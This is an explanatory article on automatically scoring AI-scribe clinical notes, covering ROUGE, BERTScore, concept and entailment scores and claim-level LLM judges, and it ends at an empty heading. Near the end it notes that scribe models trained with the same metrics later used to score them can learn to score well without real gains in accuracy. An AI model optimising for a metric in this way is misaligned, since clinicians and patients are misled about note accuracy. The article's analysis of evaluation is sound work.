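# Automatic Evaluation of Machine-Written Clinical Notes: Factual Accuracy, Internal Consistency and Omissions

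## What is a machine-written clinical note, and how can it be wrong?

A clinical note is the record that a doctor, nurse or other clinician makes of a meeting with a patient. Clinicians used to type or dictate their notes themselves, but many now use an ambient scribe, software that listens to the consultation and drafts a note for them to correct and sign. Other software can score these drafts by comparing them with what the patient and clinician said or by checking them for statements that contradict each other. How far anyone can trust those scores depends on what a note is for and how it can be wrong.

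### The parts of a note

Many clinicians write notes in the SOAP format, which has four parts: Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan. The American physician Lawrence Weed developed it in the 1960s as part of a scheme for organising records around a patient's problems. The subjective part contains what the patient reports. It usually opens with the chief complaint, one sentence on the reason for the visit, then gives the history of present illness, about a paragraph on how the problem began and what has happened since. The objective part contains findings, such as examination or blood test results. The assessment is the clinician's view of what is wrong, and the plan lists the next steps, such as drugs, tests, referrals and a follow-up date.

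The chief complaint and the history of present illness make up the history. Researchers often treat the assessment and plan as one unit too, as *Comparing Two Model Designs for Clinical Note Generation* (Brake and Schaaf, 2024) does. The assessment and plan record the decision, and the history records the evidence for it. A colleague who takes over the patient's care will often go straight to the plan and turn back to the history only if something in the plan looks odd.

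Many people besides that colleague depend on the note. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, by Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, studied a 2025 pilot in England's National Health Service (NHS) through interviews with 45 people and 16 hours of observed consultations. Medical secretaries there handled referrals to dozens of outside services, each with its own form. General practices needed the right terms in the record for a scheme that pays them according to the quality of their care. Several doctors wanted enough detail to protect themselves in a legal case, and one hospital clinician relied on the letter written after a consultation to remember the patient. Patients also read their records. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), from England's patient watchdog Healthwatch, includes several accounts of patients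 who noticed errors that a health professional had missed and that might otherwise have stayed in the record.

### From recording to signature

In the pilot that Cresswell and colleagues studied, the clinician greeted the patient, asked for consent and started the recording. During the consultation the clinician mostly avoided typing. After the recording stopped, speech-recognition software produced a transcript, and a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to generate new text) turned the transcript into a structured draft. The clinician then read and corrected the draft. If the scribe software was not connected to the electronic health record, the clinician also copied the text into the record by hand.

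Something can go wrong at every step. The speech recogniser may mishear a drug's name, and the language model may drop a detail or add one that nobody mentioned. Some information is never spoken. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh reviewed 27 articles on the subject, and the Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients experiences* lists gestures, facial expressions and emotional state among the things that scribes can miss. Clinicians in the English pilot had to add drug doses and parts of the patient's history that the draft lacked, along with prescription numbers and reimbursement codes, which people rarely say aloud. Some began to voice their reasoning so that the scribe would record it, which one GP described as talking "as if there was a ghost in the room".

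These products are already common. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026), 40% of the 598 general practitioners surveyed were using a scribe and another 23% had used one in the past. Current users applied it in 60% of their consultations on average, according to Barts Charity's *4 in 10 GPs use AI scribes despite concerns* (2026). In an earlier and larger survey, *Ambient AI in primary care*, only 14% of 1,003 UK general practitioners reported using a scribe in August 2025. The samples differ, so growth alone may not explain the gap. In the United States, 28% of physicians who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, but that question covers more than ambient scribes.

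### Five kinds of fault

*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four of the simpler errors that Healthwatch England has gathered from patients.

An addition is content in the note that the consultation does not support. One scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Many papers call this a hallucination, but the word often covers more. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any information that does not follow from the source, including incorrect and contradictory facts.

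A wrong value is an incorrect detail in the note, such as the wrong dose, date or side of the body, or a yes in place of a no. One AI scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. Another dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", so a patient whose test had found no such nerve damage read that they had it.

An omission is information established in the consultation but missing from the note. For example, one summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. Omissions are harder to identify than the other faults because a note is supposed to leave out most of the conversation. In Brake and Schaaf's test set of 543 consultations, the average conversation ran to about 3,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the average note to about 510. Croxford and colleagues therefore count an item as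 omitted only if a medical professional would have included it, which always involves some judgement.

An internal contradiction is a pair of statements in the same note that cannot both be true. An omission between sections is a problem raised in the history but not addressed in the assessment and plan, or treated in the plan but not raised in the history. Even careful people can confuse the two. Brake and Schaaf asked five reviewers the same question on a form, whether the sections of a note were coherent with one another. Two of them, both medical experts, marked a note down when something in the history had no counterpart in the plan. The other three looked only for contradictions.

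### A consultation and its note

The following consultation is invented. A 58-year-old woman sees her general practitioner.

1. The patient says that her left knee has hurt for three weeks, mostly on the stairs.
2. She has not fallen or twisted it.
3. She takes two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol at night, which helps a little.
4. The doctor asks about allergies, and she answers that penicillin gives her a rash.
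5. She adds that she has felt low since she retired in the spring.
6. The doctor is sorry to hear it, and goes back to the knee.
7. The doctor suspects early osteoarthritis and says that there is no time to examine the knee today, so the physiotherapist will do it.
8. They agree on a referral to physiotherapy for the left knee, the same paracetamol as before, and a review in six weeks.

The scribe produces this draft:

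> Chief complaint: Left knee pain.
>
> History of present illness: 58-year-old woman with a three-week history of left knee pain, worse on stairs. No fall or twisting injury. Takes paracetamol 1 g at night with some relief. Reports low mood since retiring in the spring.
>
> Objective: Knee examined. No swelling, full range of movement.
>
> Assessment and plan: Probable early osteoarthritis of the right knee. Refer to physiotherapy. Continue paracetamol 1 g at night. Review in six weeks.

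The draft note is fluent and mostly correct. It correctly records two 500 mg tablets as "Paracetamol 1 g", although the patient never used those words. But it has four faults, and whether a checker can find them depends on what the checker compares the note with.

| Fault | Kind | Does the note match the consultation? | Does the note agree with itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left knee in the history, right knee in the plan | Wrong value and internal contradiction | No | No |
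| Penicillin allergy missing | Omission | No | Yes |
| Examination that never took place | Addition | No | Yes |
| Low mood in the history, nothing in the plan | Omission between sections | Yes | No |

### Two comparisons

Checking a note against the consultation requires a recording or a transcript. The checker looks at whether the conversation supports each statement in the note, and whether the note includes everything important from the conversation. Sometimes the checker instead compares the note with a reference note that a person wrote or corrected. ROUGE, for example, measures the overlap in words between the two notes.

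Checking a note for internal consistency requires only the note, so a clinician can do it years later, after the recording is gone. The checker looks at whether all parts of the note can be true at once and whether the plan addresses each problem in the history.

If the doctor in the example changes "right" to "left" and adds a line about mood to the plan, the note becomes internally consistent. But it still contains an examination that never happened, and the next doctor to prescribe an antibiotic will find no warning about penicillin. Suppose the doctor instead corrects the knee, deletes the examination and enters the allergy, but adds nothing about mood to the plan. Every line then matches the consultation, because the doctor did not follow up the patient's remark in line 6. People may disagree about whether that gap is the scribe's fault, but a doctor about to sign would want to know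 about it.

Each comparison also has limits. The note alone shows that "left" and "right" contradict each other, but only the consultation can show which is correct. The transcript is a poor record of anything people do in silence. Line 7 rules out an examination here, but in most real consultations a doctor who bends a knee and finds nothing wrong may not mention it, and a checker with only the transcript cannot tell a silent examination from an invented one. Brake and Schaaf left the objective section out of their generated notes because doctors had often not spoken its contents aloud.

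Not every mismatch inside a note is a contradiction. Brake and Schaaf print sample passages in which the patient complains of pain in the left foot and the plan mentions an upcoming left knee replacement. These details are consistent because, as the next sentence explains, the doctor expects the knee operation to help the foot.

### Why score notes automatically, and what "reliable" means

The obvious way to find these faults is to have clinicians read the notes. Croxford and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard, but they note that it requires people with clinical knowledge, who have little time to spare. These reviewers also need training, because without clear guidance they fall back on their own idea of the task. Many projects have used only one evaluator. Brake and Schaaf had more than a thousand notes to evaluate, from two systems and 543 test consultations, but their five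 reviewers had the time and budget to read only 80.

A health service that produces millions of notes cannot have a second clinician reread them all, and in England no regulator does that checking instead. Stanciuc counted 27 scribes in use there in August 2026 and reported that the medicines and devices regulator had classified none of them as a medical device, which would have led to testing before deployment. According to Healthwatch, it is also unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes. Finding out would mean scoring a great many notes of both kinds in the same way, which software could do quickly if its scores were reliable.

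For a checker of clinical notes, reliable has three parts. The checker should agree with careful reviewers, by more than luck. Raw agreement is a bad guide here because most notes are sound on most points. If reviewers find a given fault in 5 notes out of 100, a program that passes every note agrees with them 95% of the time and catches nothing. Researchers therefore use kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

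kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the program that passes everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.95, and kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

The checker should also raise few false alarms. Its detection rate is the share of faulty notes that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound notes that it flags. If 50 of 1,000 notes are faulty, a checker with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 40 faulty notes and 95 sound ones, so about seven in ten of its warnings are wrong. A doctor who sees that many false alarms will probably soon stop reading the warnings.

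The checker should also give the same answer each time it checks the same note. A word-overlap score always does, because it only counts matching words. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it may flag the missing penicillin allergy in one run and pass the same note in the next. A fair test therefore runs such a checker several times on the same notes and reports how often its result changes.

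## What does a ROUGE score say about a clinical note?

In 2004, Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), a family of scores for computer-written summaries. For a clinical note, each score measures how many words, or sequences of words, the draft shares with the reference note. *Measuring the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes* (Dahlberg, Käenniemi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies in which language models wrote clinical notes. ROUGE and BLEU, a similar score from machine translation, dominated the reported results.

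### Counting shared words

ROUGE-1 counts single words. If the reference contains "knee" three times and the draft contains it twice, the two texts share it twice. Three numbers come from the count of shared words:

- ROUGE-1 recall = shared words / words in the reference
- ROUGE-1 precision = shared words / words in the draft
- ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall falls when the draft lacks words that the reference has, and precision falls when the draft has words that the reference lacks. F1 is low if either is low. A paper that reports a single ROUGE-1 score may mean any of the three. For example, *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* (Chim, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for recall. The review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* lists inconsistent implementations of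 such scores among the obstacles to comparing studies.

Suppose the seven-word reference is "patient has pain in the left knee". The draft "patient has pain in the right knee" shares six of those words, so its recall, precision and F1 are all 6/7, or 0.86. The draft "he reports left knee soreness" is correct but shares only "left" and "knee", so its recall is 2/7, its precision is 2/5 and its F1 is 0.33. The draft that names the wrong knee therefore scores more than twice as high as the correct one.

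ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of each text. Both account for word order, which ROUGE-1 ignores, but they rank the two drafts the same way.

| Draft | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has pain in the right knee (wrong) | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
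| He reports left knee soreness (correct) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

In a whole note, one wrong word changes the score even less. The invented draft in the previous section has about 75 words, so writing "right" for "left" in the plan lowers its ROUGE-1 by little more than 0.01. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind at Suki, a company that sells an ambient scribe. They took 40 reference notes from ACI-Bench, a public collection of 207 role-played consultations with their notes, and planted eleven kinds of defect in them, one at a time. They scored each damaged note against its undamaged original. No defect changed any of the reference-based scores, including ROUGE, by more than 0.037.

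Harmless differences in wording can move the score further than that. Ahmed and Sadeque (2026), in *Clinical Note Generation From Doctor-Patient Conversations*, trained several models to summarise short consultations. Llama-3-8B reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.457 and Mistral-7B only 0.389, a gap that looks large on a results table, but the physician who graded a sample of the notes gave them almost the same mark, 4.72 and 4.71 out of 5. Those texts were much shorter than ACI-Bench notes, so each word affected the score more, and one physician's grades are weak evidence.

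### Matching meanings instead of words

BERTScore is meant to fix the problem with paraphrase. A language model turns every word of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The program matches each word in the draft with the most similar word in the reference, and the average similarity is the precision. Matching each word in the reference with the most similar word in the draft gives the recall, and F1 combines the two as before.

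The review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", which mean the same thing but share only the word "no". ROUGE therefore scores them as nearly unrelated, while BERTScore can rate them as close. The review also warns that BERTScore may reward statements that are plausible but wrong. "Left" and "right" occur in the same kinds of sentence, so BERTScore's vectors for them are likely to be similar, and swapping them may lower a draft's score very little.

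BERTScore values also tend to fall in a narrow range. Across the six versions that Ahmed and Sadeque tested, BERTScore ranged only from 0.890 to 0.906, while ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.368 to 0.457. Dahlberg and colleagues deliberately changed synthetic notes and compared how the scores responded. Word-overlap scores fell when facts were deleted or altered, but also when text was correctly paraphrased. Scores based on meaning fell less for paraphrases and still responded to relevant changes, although the results varied with the model and the language.

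### Twenty-one scores against human error counts

Invented sentences and planted defects show what a score can miss, but not how well it tracks the errors in ordinary drafts. Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft studied this with seven datasets in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*. One dataset had 400 summaries of short doctor-patient dialogues, and another had 182 summaries of radiology reports. The other five came from Consult, an in-house collection of consultation notes, and included 54 whole notes and thousands of separate sections.

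For the first two datasets and the 54 whole notes, annotators with a medical background split each draft and each reference into single facts. They compared the two lists, went back to the source conversation where necessary, and counted facts that were correct, incorrect, invented or missing. Incorrect facts were errors such as a wrong dose or year, which the study kept apart from invented ones. Four rates come from the counts:

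- Factual precision = correct facts / facts in the draft
- Factual recall = correct facts / facts in the reference
- Addition rate (the paper calls it the hallucination rate) = invented facts / facts in the draft
- Omission rate = omitted facts / facts in the reference

For the separate sections, annotators used a faster method, highlighting wrong words and phrases and marking where information was missing. The two error rates were the number of invented phrases per word of the draft and the number of omitted phrases per word of the reference. An error that appeared twice in a section could count twice.

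The study began with more than 50 scores and variants and kept the 21 that performed best in early tests on two of the collections, so its results show these scores in a favourable light. It measured how closely each one followed the human counts with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line, 0 when there is no such relation and −1 when one falls as the other rises. A useful score should have a strongly negative correlation with errors. ROUGE-1 recall had these:

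| Texts | Drafts | Words per reference | Factual recall | Additions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short dialogue summaries | 400 | 36 | 0.57 | 0.02 | −0.60 |
| Radiology summaries | 182 | 28 | 0.55 | −0.22 | −0.74 |
| Whole consultation notes | 54 | 214 | 0.80 | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| History of present illness | 3,397 | 336 | not measured | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Assessment | 3,141 | 177 | not measured | −0.33 | −0.21 |
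| Examination | 2,144 | 137 | not measured | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Results | 540 | 15 | not measured | −0.09 | −0.19 |

ROUGE did well on the 54 whole notes. ROUGE-1 recall correlated with omission rates at −0.84, so it accounted for about 70% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Recall was a poorer guide to additions, but ROUGE-1 precision correlated with them at −0.73. As the formulas would suggest, missing content lowers recall and extra content lowers precision. F1 combines the two, so a paper that reports only F1 doesn't show which kind of error a system makes.

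The correlations were weaker on the thousands of history and assessment sections. Across recall, precision and F1, ROUGE-1 correlated with additions and omissions at −0.18 to −0.45. Even the strongest correlation, between precision and additions in the assessment, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. A correlation of −0.2 accounts for 4%. BERTScore did no better. Its recall correlated with omissions at −0.85 on the whole notes, but at −0.18 on the histories and −0.19 on the assessments.

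The small number of whole notes does not explain the gap, because with 54 notes a correlation of −0.84 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.74 to −0.90, far from −0.2. But the annotators counted facts in the whole notes and highlighted phrases in the sections, and a whole note also contains far more varied material to score than a single section does. The study does not separate the effects of these two differences. The safest reading is that ROUGE recall can help to pick out whole notes that leave a lot out, but gives very little information about whether a particular history or assessment is sound.

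The human counts were not perfect either. Agreement between annotators averaged 0.67 on the same correlation scale, so on the 54 notes ROUGE correlated with the labels more closely than annotators typically did with each other. That average covers several datasets and may understate the agreement on these notes. Still, when a simple word count matches the labels better than a trained annotator typically would, it is worth checking where the references came from.

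### References that began as machine drafts

Ben Abacha and colleagues give a partial explanation. Summarisation software drafted the reference notes in the Consult collection, and people then corrected them. Someone correcting a draft usually leaves its sound sentences unchanged. If similar software wrote the draft under test, most of its differences from the reference are corrections, so word overlap roughly measures how many errors the draft contains. A reference note that a clinician writes from scratch differs from the draft in almost every sentence, whether or not the draft is wrong.

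Two other studies show the size of this effect. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, physicians' edited versions of machine drafts had an average ROUGE-L of 0.83 with the drafts and 0.69 with notes written by hand. In the clinician study by Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and the time needed to correct a draft was 0.63 when the reference was the corrected draft and 0.33 when it was the consulting clinician's own note.

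The 54 whole notes came from the same private Consult collection as the sections, so the editing cannot explain why ROUGE did so much better on the whole notes. The editing does suggest that −0.84 is too optimistic for references that people write from scratch. ACI-Bench, one of the main public test sets, has the same problem. According to Chim and colleagues, its notes also began as automatic drafts that experts then edited.

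### Errors in the reference notes

Overlap scores treat the reference note as the right answer. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked that assumption in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, while building a test of whether language models can spot omissions. They took 53 notes from PriMock57, a collection of mock British primary care consultations, and 45 from ACI-Bench, and had a language model list every discrepancy between each note and the transcript of its consultation. They told the model not to count valid paraphrases. A discrepancy counted as material if it could change how someone understands or manages the patient.

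All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. Missing facts were the most common kind in both collections. The others were plain errors, statements the transcript did not support, and guesses recorded as certainties. In one case, a remark that the patient probably had "a little contusion" was recorded as a definite diagnosis.

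The figure of 98 out of 98 depends on a strict standard. One model did all the checking, and PriMock57's notes are short case summaries by design, so many of their "missing" facts are things the doctor reasonably left out. Fox and colleagues also work at Composo, which sells evaluation software. They put more weight on the number of discrepancies per note than on the 100%, and that number is what matters for scoring. Even if half of the material discrepancies were false alarms, an average reference would still have several.

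In a second audit, by Gupta and colleagues at Suki, three clinicians divided up the 40 ACI-Bench reference notes and judged all 1,878 sentences, along with 2,062 facts that a model had extracted from the transcripts. The clinicians did not see the automatic checkers' verdicts, but the person who later settled the disagreements did. All 40 notes omitted something from the discussion, and 32 contained at least one addition. One note described an examination of the left wrist for a patient who had come about pain in the right arm. If the doctor in fact examined the right wrist, a scribe that recorded this correctly would lose credit.

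Some mismatches are not errors. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) separates the statements in a clinician's note that the transcript supports from those it does not. A therapist may base the unsupported statements on watching and handling the patient, on measurements or on the chart. These statements may be true, but a scribe that works only from audio cannot produce them, so they lower its recall however well it does its job.

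The human reference can also be worse than the machine's draft. In *Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023), ten physicians compared summaries by GPT-4 with summaries by human experts. They preferred the machine's summary in 36% of cases and the human's in 19%, and rated the rest as equal. A score based on similarity to the human summary penalises the machine's summary for being different even when it is better. In the same study, the overlap and meaning-based scores had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the physicians' judgements.

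### The case for ROUGE

Researchers still use ROUGE because it is fast, gives the same result every time, and needs neither an expert nor access to a commercial model. Its cost advantage has shrunk, though. Gupta and colleagues paid $5.90 per 1,000 notes to ask a language model one broad question about each note, which many research teams can afford.

Chim and colleagues make the most specific argument for ROUGE-1 recall. Drugs, findings and diagnoses usually appear in notes under their exact names, so a draft that contains the reference's words probably contains much of its content. ROUGE can also score a note of any length, whereas many models behind BERTScore accept only 512 tokens. In Ben Abacha and colleagues' Consult collection, 31% of the summaries were longer than that, so anyone using BERTScore with one of these models has to truncate them or score them in pieces.

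Chim and colleagues' own results show the limits of this argument. They also measured completeness by splitting notes into single facts and checking whether one note supported the facts of the other. Under their plainest instructions, the model Mixtral-8×22B had higher word recall than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a ROUGE-1 of 0.57 versus 0.51) but lower recall of facts (a completeness of 0.74 versus 0.81).

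Some researchers combine several scores in the hope that their faults will cancel out. In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) averaged seven scores, including three versions of ROUGE and two based on word vectors, to compare three models on 326 consultations. He also had two language models grade the notes. GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode (in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers) switched off ranked first by both methods, and the notes scored worse by both when he switched it on. This agreement gives some support for using overlap scores to choose between systems. But the two graders also saw the reference note, and Faisal acknowledges that they may have partly rewarded likeness to it, so the two methods were not fully independent.

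Studies of medical scan reports give mixed evidence on whether ROUGE agrees with expert judgement. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), a study of dental scan reports, found that BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated with clinicians' preferences at 0.53 to 0.56 in absolute value. It recommends them as a quick proxy for preference and completeness, with experts still checking safety. *CTest-Metric* (2026) compared scores with expert ratings on 175 CT cases that its team had classed as conflicting. Text-overlap scores correlated with the ratings at only 0.26 to 0.35, while GREEN, a score designed for radiology reports, reached 0.7. Scan reports are shorter and more formulaic than consultation notes, so neither result applies directly to those notes.

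Newer studies of clinical notes often report ROUGE alongside other measures. *ASCRIBE* (2026), a system for SOAP notes in Thai, reports ROUGE-L along with language-model checks of whether the note contains the reference's facts and whether the transcript supports each statement. *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation* replaces overlap scores with fact-by-fact checks, on the grounds that ROUGE-like scores do not capture fidelity to the transcript. Dahlberg and colleagues consider overlap scores useful for quick checks but inadequate as a measure of quality. A sensible use of ROUGE is to score successive versions of a scribe against the same references. If recall suddenly drops, the new version may be leaving things out, and somebody should read the notes.

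### Why overlap cannot compare two sections

All of these scores compare a draft with another text, so none of them compares the history in a note with the plan in the same note. Scoring each section separately does not change this, because the program then compares the draft's history with the reference's history and the draft's plan with the reference's plan.

As a result, a note can contradict itself and still score almost as high as a correct one. In the invented consultation about knee pain, a correct reference would have "left" in the chief complaint, the history and the plan. The draft has "right" only in the plan, so one word in about 75 is wrong and its ROUGE-1 is roughly 0.99. A draft with "right" in all three places would be consistent but would score lower, at 0.96, because three words would be wrong.

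ROUGE-1 can give a perfect score even when two facts have been swapped. "Left knee replaced in 2019. Right knee now painful" and "Right knee replaced in 2019. Left knee now painful" contain the same words, so their ROUGE-1 score is 1.0. Their ROUGE-2 score is lower, but still 0.88.

Leaving a problem out of one section of a note when another section mentions it can have no effect on the ROUGE score. If the reference is the doctor's own corrected note and its plan also leaves out the patient's low mood, the draft matches the reference on that point.

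Measuring the word overlap between a note's history and its plan would not show whether they are consistent either, because the two sections are supposed to contain different words. "Refer to physiotherapy" is a reasonable response to "worse on stairs", though the phrases have no words in common. "Left knee" and "right knee" share half their words but conflict. Brake and Schaaf compared two note generators, one of which wrote each section without access to the others, and their ROUGE scores differed by less than 1%.

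## Can a factuality metric tell whether a note is true to the consultation?

A factuality metric scores how well one text supports the statements in another. It should credit a correct statement whatever its wording and penalize a wrong one even if only one word is off, which ROUGE cannot do. The supporting text may be a reference note, a transcript of the consultation or the patient's earlier records. A draft note can agree with one of these but not the others, so readers need to know which text the program used to interpret a score.

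### Comparing medical concepts

The simplest design compares the medical concepts in the draft with those in the reference note. *ACI-BENCH* (2023), the paper behind the public collection of role-played consultations, introduced a score of this kind called MEDCON. A program searches both notes for terms in the Unified Medical Language System, a database that links the different names of each medical concept. It keeps only certain groups of concepts, such as disorders, drugs and anatomy, and calculates precision, recall and F1 from the concepts the notes share, as ROUGE-1 does from shared words.

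"Paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are the same concept, so a draft loses nothing by using one for the other.

Suppose the program finds six concepts in a correct reference for the invented knee consultation: knee pain, injury, paracetamol, penicillin allergy, low mood and osteoarthritis. The draft has all of these except the allergy and adds swelling, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 5/6, or 0.83. The missing allergy lowers the score, as it should. But the draft reads "No swelling". If it had wrongly recorded a swollen knee, the score would still be 0.83, because the program matches the names of concepts and ignores the "no" in front of them. Dropping "null" from "null demyelination", as one scribe did, would not have lowered the score either. Doses and dates mostly fall outside the chosen groups of concepts.

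*ACI-BENCH* averages MEDCON with ROUGE, BERTScore and another similarity score. Researchers still use MEDCON, and *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* reports it alongside a finer comparison of individual statements.

### Testing each sentence for entailment

An entailment model is a program trained on pairs of sentences to estimate the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, compared ways of turning such a model into a score for a whole summary. The basic method came from earlier research and has four steps:

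1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Run the model on every pair of one source sentence and one summary sentence.
3. Give each summary sentence the highest probability of entailment that any source sentence produces.
4. Average these values over the summary.

In the knee note, "Review in six weeks" should score well, because line 8 of the consultation implies it. "Probable early osteoarthritis of the right knee" should score badly, because no line mentions the right knee. A correct "left knee" might also score badly, because the doctor names the disease in line 7 and only lines 1 and 8 give the side. For statements that draw on several sentences, Glover and colleagues joined the best-matching source sentences into one passage and reran the model on it. They also tried running it on the whole source at once.

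The gains were small. Across six public test sets, balanced accuracy was 75.1% for the basic method, 76.1% with joined sentences and 76.4% with the whole source. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on sound summaries and the accuracy on faulty ones, so guessing gives 50%. Splitting the summary into units smaller than a sentence lowered the result. So did subtracting the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, which cut the basic method to 69.0%. The better version therefore leaves out the probability of contradiction, so a note that records a patient's first answer can still get a high score even if the patient corrected it a minute later.

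All six test sets were English news articles and their summaries, and even there the basic method's accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 89.9%. Consultations are harder in at least two ways. The whole-source version read at most 500 tokens, a fraction of a typical consultation. Facts in a conversation are also often split between a question and its answer, so neither "Any allergies?" nor "Penicillin" states the allergy on its own.

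Medical language also makes the task harder. In *DocLens*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested models on MedNLI, a set of sentence pairs that require medical knowledge. TRUE, a general-purpose entailment model, classified 81.9% of the pairs correctly, and GPT-4 classified 92.8%. TRUE made more than twice as many errors as GPT-4, and these pairs are much easier to judge than a rambling conversation.

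Brake and Schaaf evaluated clinical notes with a version of Glover and colleagues' method trained for medical concepts, and called the result "Factuality". But they compared each draft with the reference note, so their score measures whether the draft has the same facts as a person's note, including that note's errors and gaps.

### Precision and recall over facts

Newer metrics break the text into single facts, called claims, and use a large language model to check each one. In *DocLens*, GPT-4 lists the claims in the draft and in the reference, and an evaluator model scores each claim 1 if the other text supports it and 0 if not. Claim precision is the share of the draft's claims that the reference supports, and claim recall is the share of the reference's claims that the draft supports. They correspond to the factual precision and recall of Ben Abacha and colleagues, except that a program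 does the counting instead of annotators. Claim precision against a reference also penalises true statements that the reference's writer left out. Xie and colleagues intend this, because they use the score to measure conciseness as well as accuracy. To test whether a note is true to the consultation, its claims have to be checked against the consultation instead of the reference.

The draft of the knee note makes 16 claims, leaving out the patient's age and sex, which the practice already has on file.

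| Part of the draft | Claims | Supported by the consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint and history | Left knee pain; for three weeks; worse on stairs; no fall; no twisting injury; paracetamol 1 g at night; some relief; low mood since retiring | 8 of 8 |
| Objective | Knee examined; no swelling; full range of movement | 0 of 3 |
| Assessment and plan | Probable early osteoarthritis; it is in the right knee; refer to physiotherapy; continue paracetamol; review in six weeks | 4 of 5 |

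Precision is 12/16, or 0.75. About 15 facts from the consultation belong in the note, and the draft has 12 of them, so recall is 12/15, or 0.80. The three missing facts are the penicillin allergy, the correct side of the osteoarthritis and the decision to leave the examination to the physiotherapist.

Both numbers depend on how the program splits the text into claims. If it keeps "Probable early osteoarthritis of the right knee" as one claim, precision becomes 11/15, or 0.73, even though the note hasn't changed.

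If the doctor deletes the examination and corrects the knee, the draft has 13 claims left and the consultation supports them all. Precision is then 1.0, even though the penicillin allergy is still missing. A note that said only "Left knee pain for three weeks" would also have a precision of 1.0, but its recall would be 2/15.

The same gap appears in real evaluations. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) scored the 250 reference notes in a collection of synthetic consultations. The notes averaged 0.989 for factual accuracy, which alone would make them look nearly perfect, but they covered only 82.5% of the key facts. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* measures recall on its own, using a panel of language models to look for each key fact in a summary.

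Averages over claims also give every claim the same weight. Fatehi and colleagues at Optum, an American health services company, compared notes by GPT-4.1 with notes by a much smaller model that runs on a single computer. Mean factual accuracy differed little, at 0.992 for GPT-4.1 and 0.984 for the small model, but the small model's notes contained 13 critical additions and GPT-4.1's contained one. *ASCRIBE* addresses this problem for recall by sorting facts into six levels of clinical significance and calculating a separate recall for the top three, which include drug allergies.

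### Checking claims against the transcript

*DocLens* has a second pair of scores that use the conversation. The scribe must cite the lines of dialogue behind each statement, and the evaluator checks whether those lines support it. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited lines fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that the statement needs. If the knee note cited lines 2, 3 and 8 for "Continue paracetamol 1 g at night", the statement would pass because lines 3 and 8 support it, but line 2 would count as surplus. Doctors can use these citations to check a doubtful statement quickly, but a true statement fails if its citation is wrong.

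More recent metrics usually drop the citations and give the evaluator the whole transcript. In SOAPPrecision, the version used in *ASCRIBE*, an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to evaluate text that another system wrote) decides whether the transcript explicitly supports each statement in the note. SOAPPrecision doesn't split the note into claims first. Fatehi and colleagues do, and they test the claims section by section.

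High scores on these metrics should be read cautiously because developers now use the metrics to improve the notes. In *ASCRIBE*, the team used SOAPPrecision and the matching recall score as rewards to train a small model, and then used both to evaluate it. Fatehi and colleagues put each note through up to three rounds of revision guided by the same checker that later scored it. A system can learn to score well on a particular metric without an equal gain in accuracy as judged by doctors, so an independent check by clinicians matters more for these systems than for those developed without the metric.

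### VeriFact and the 93% figure

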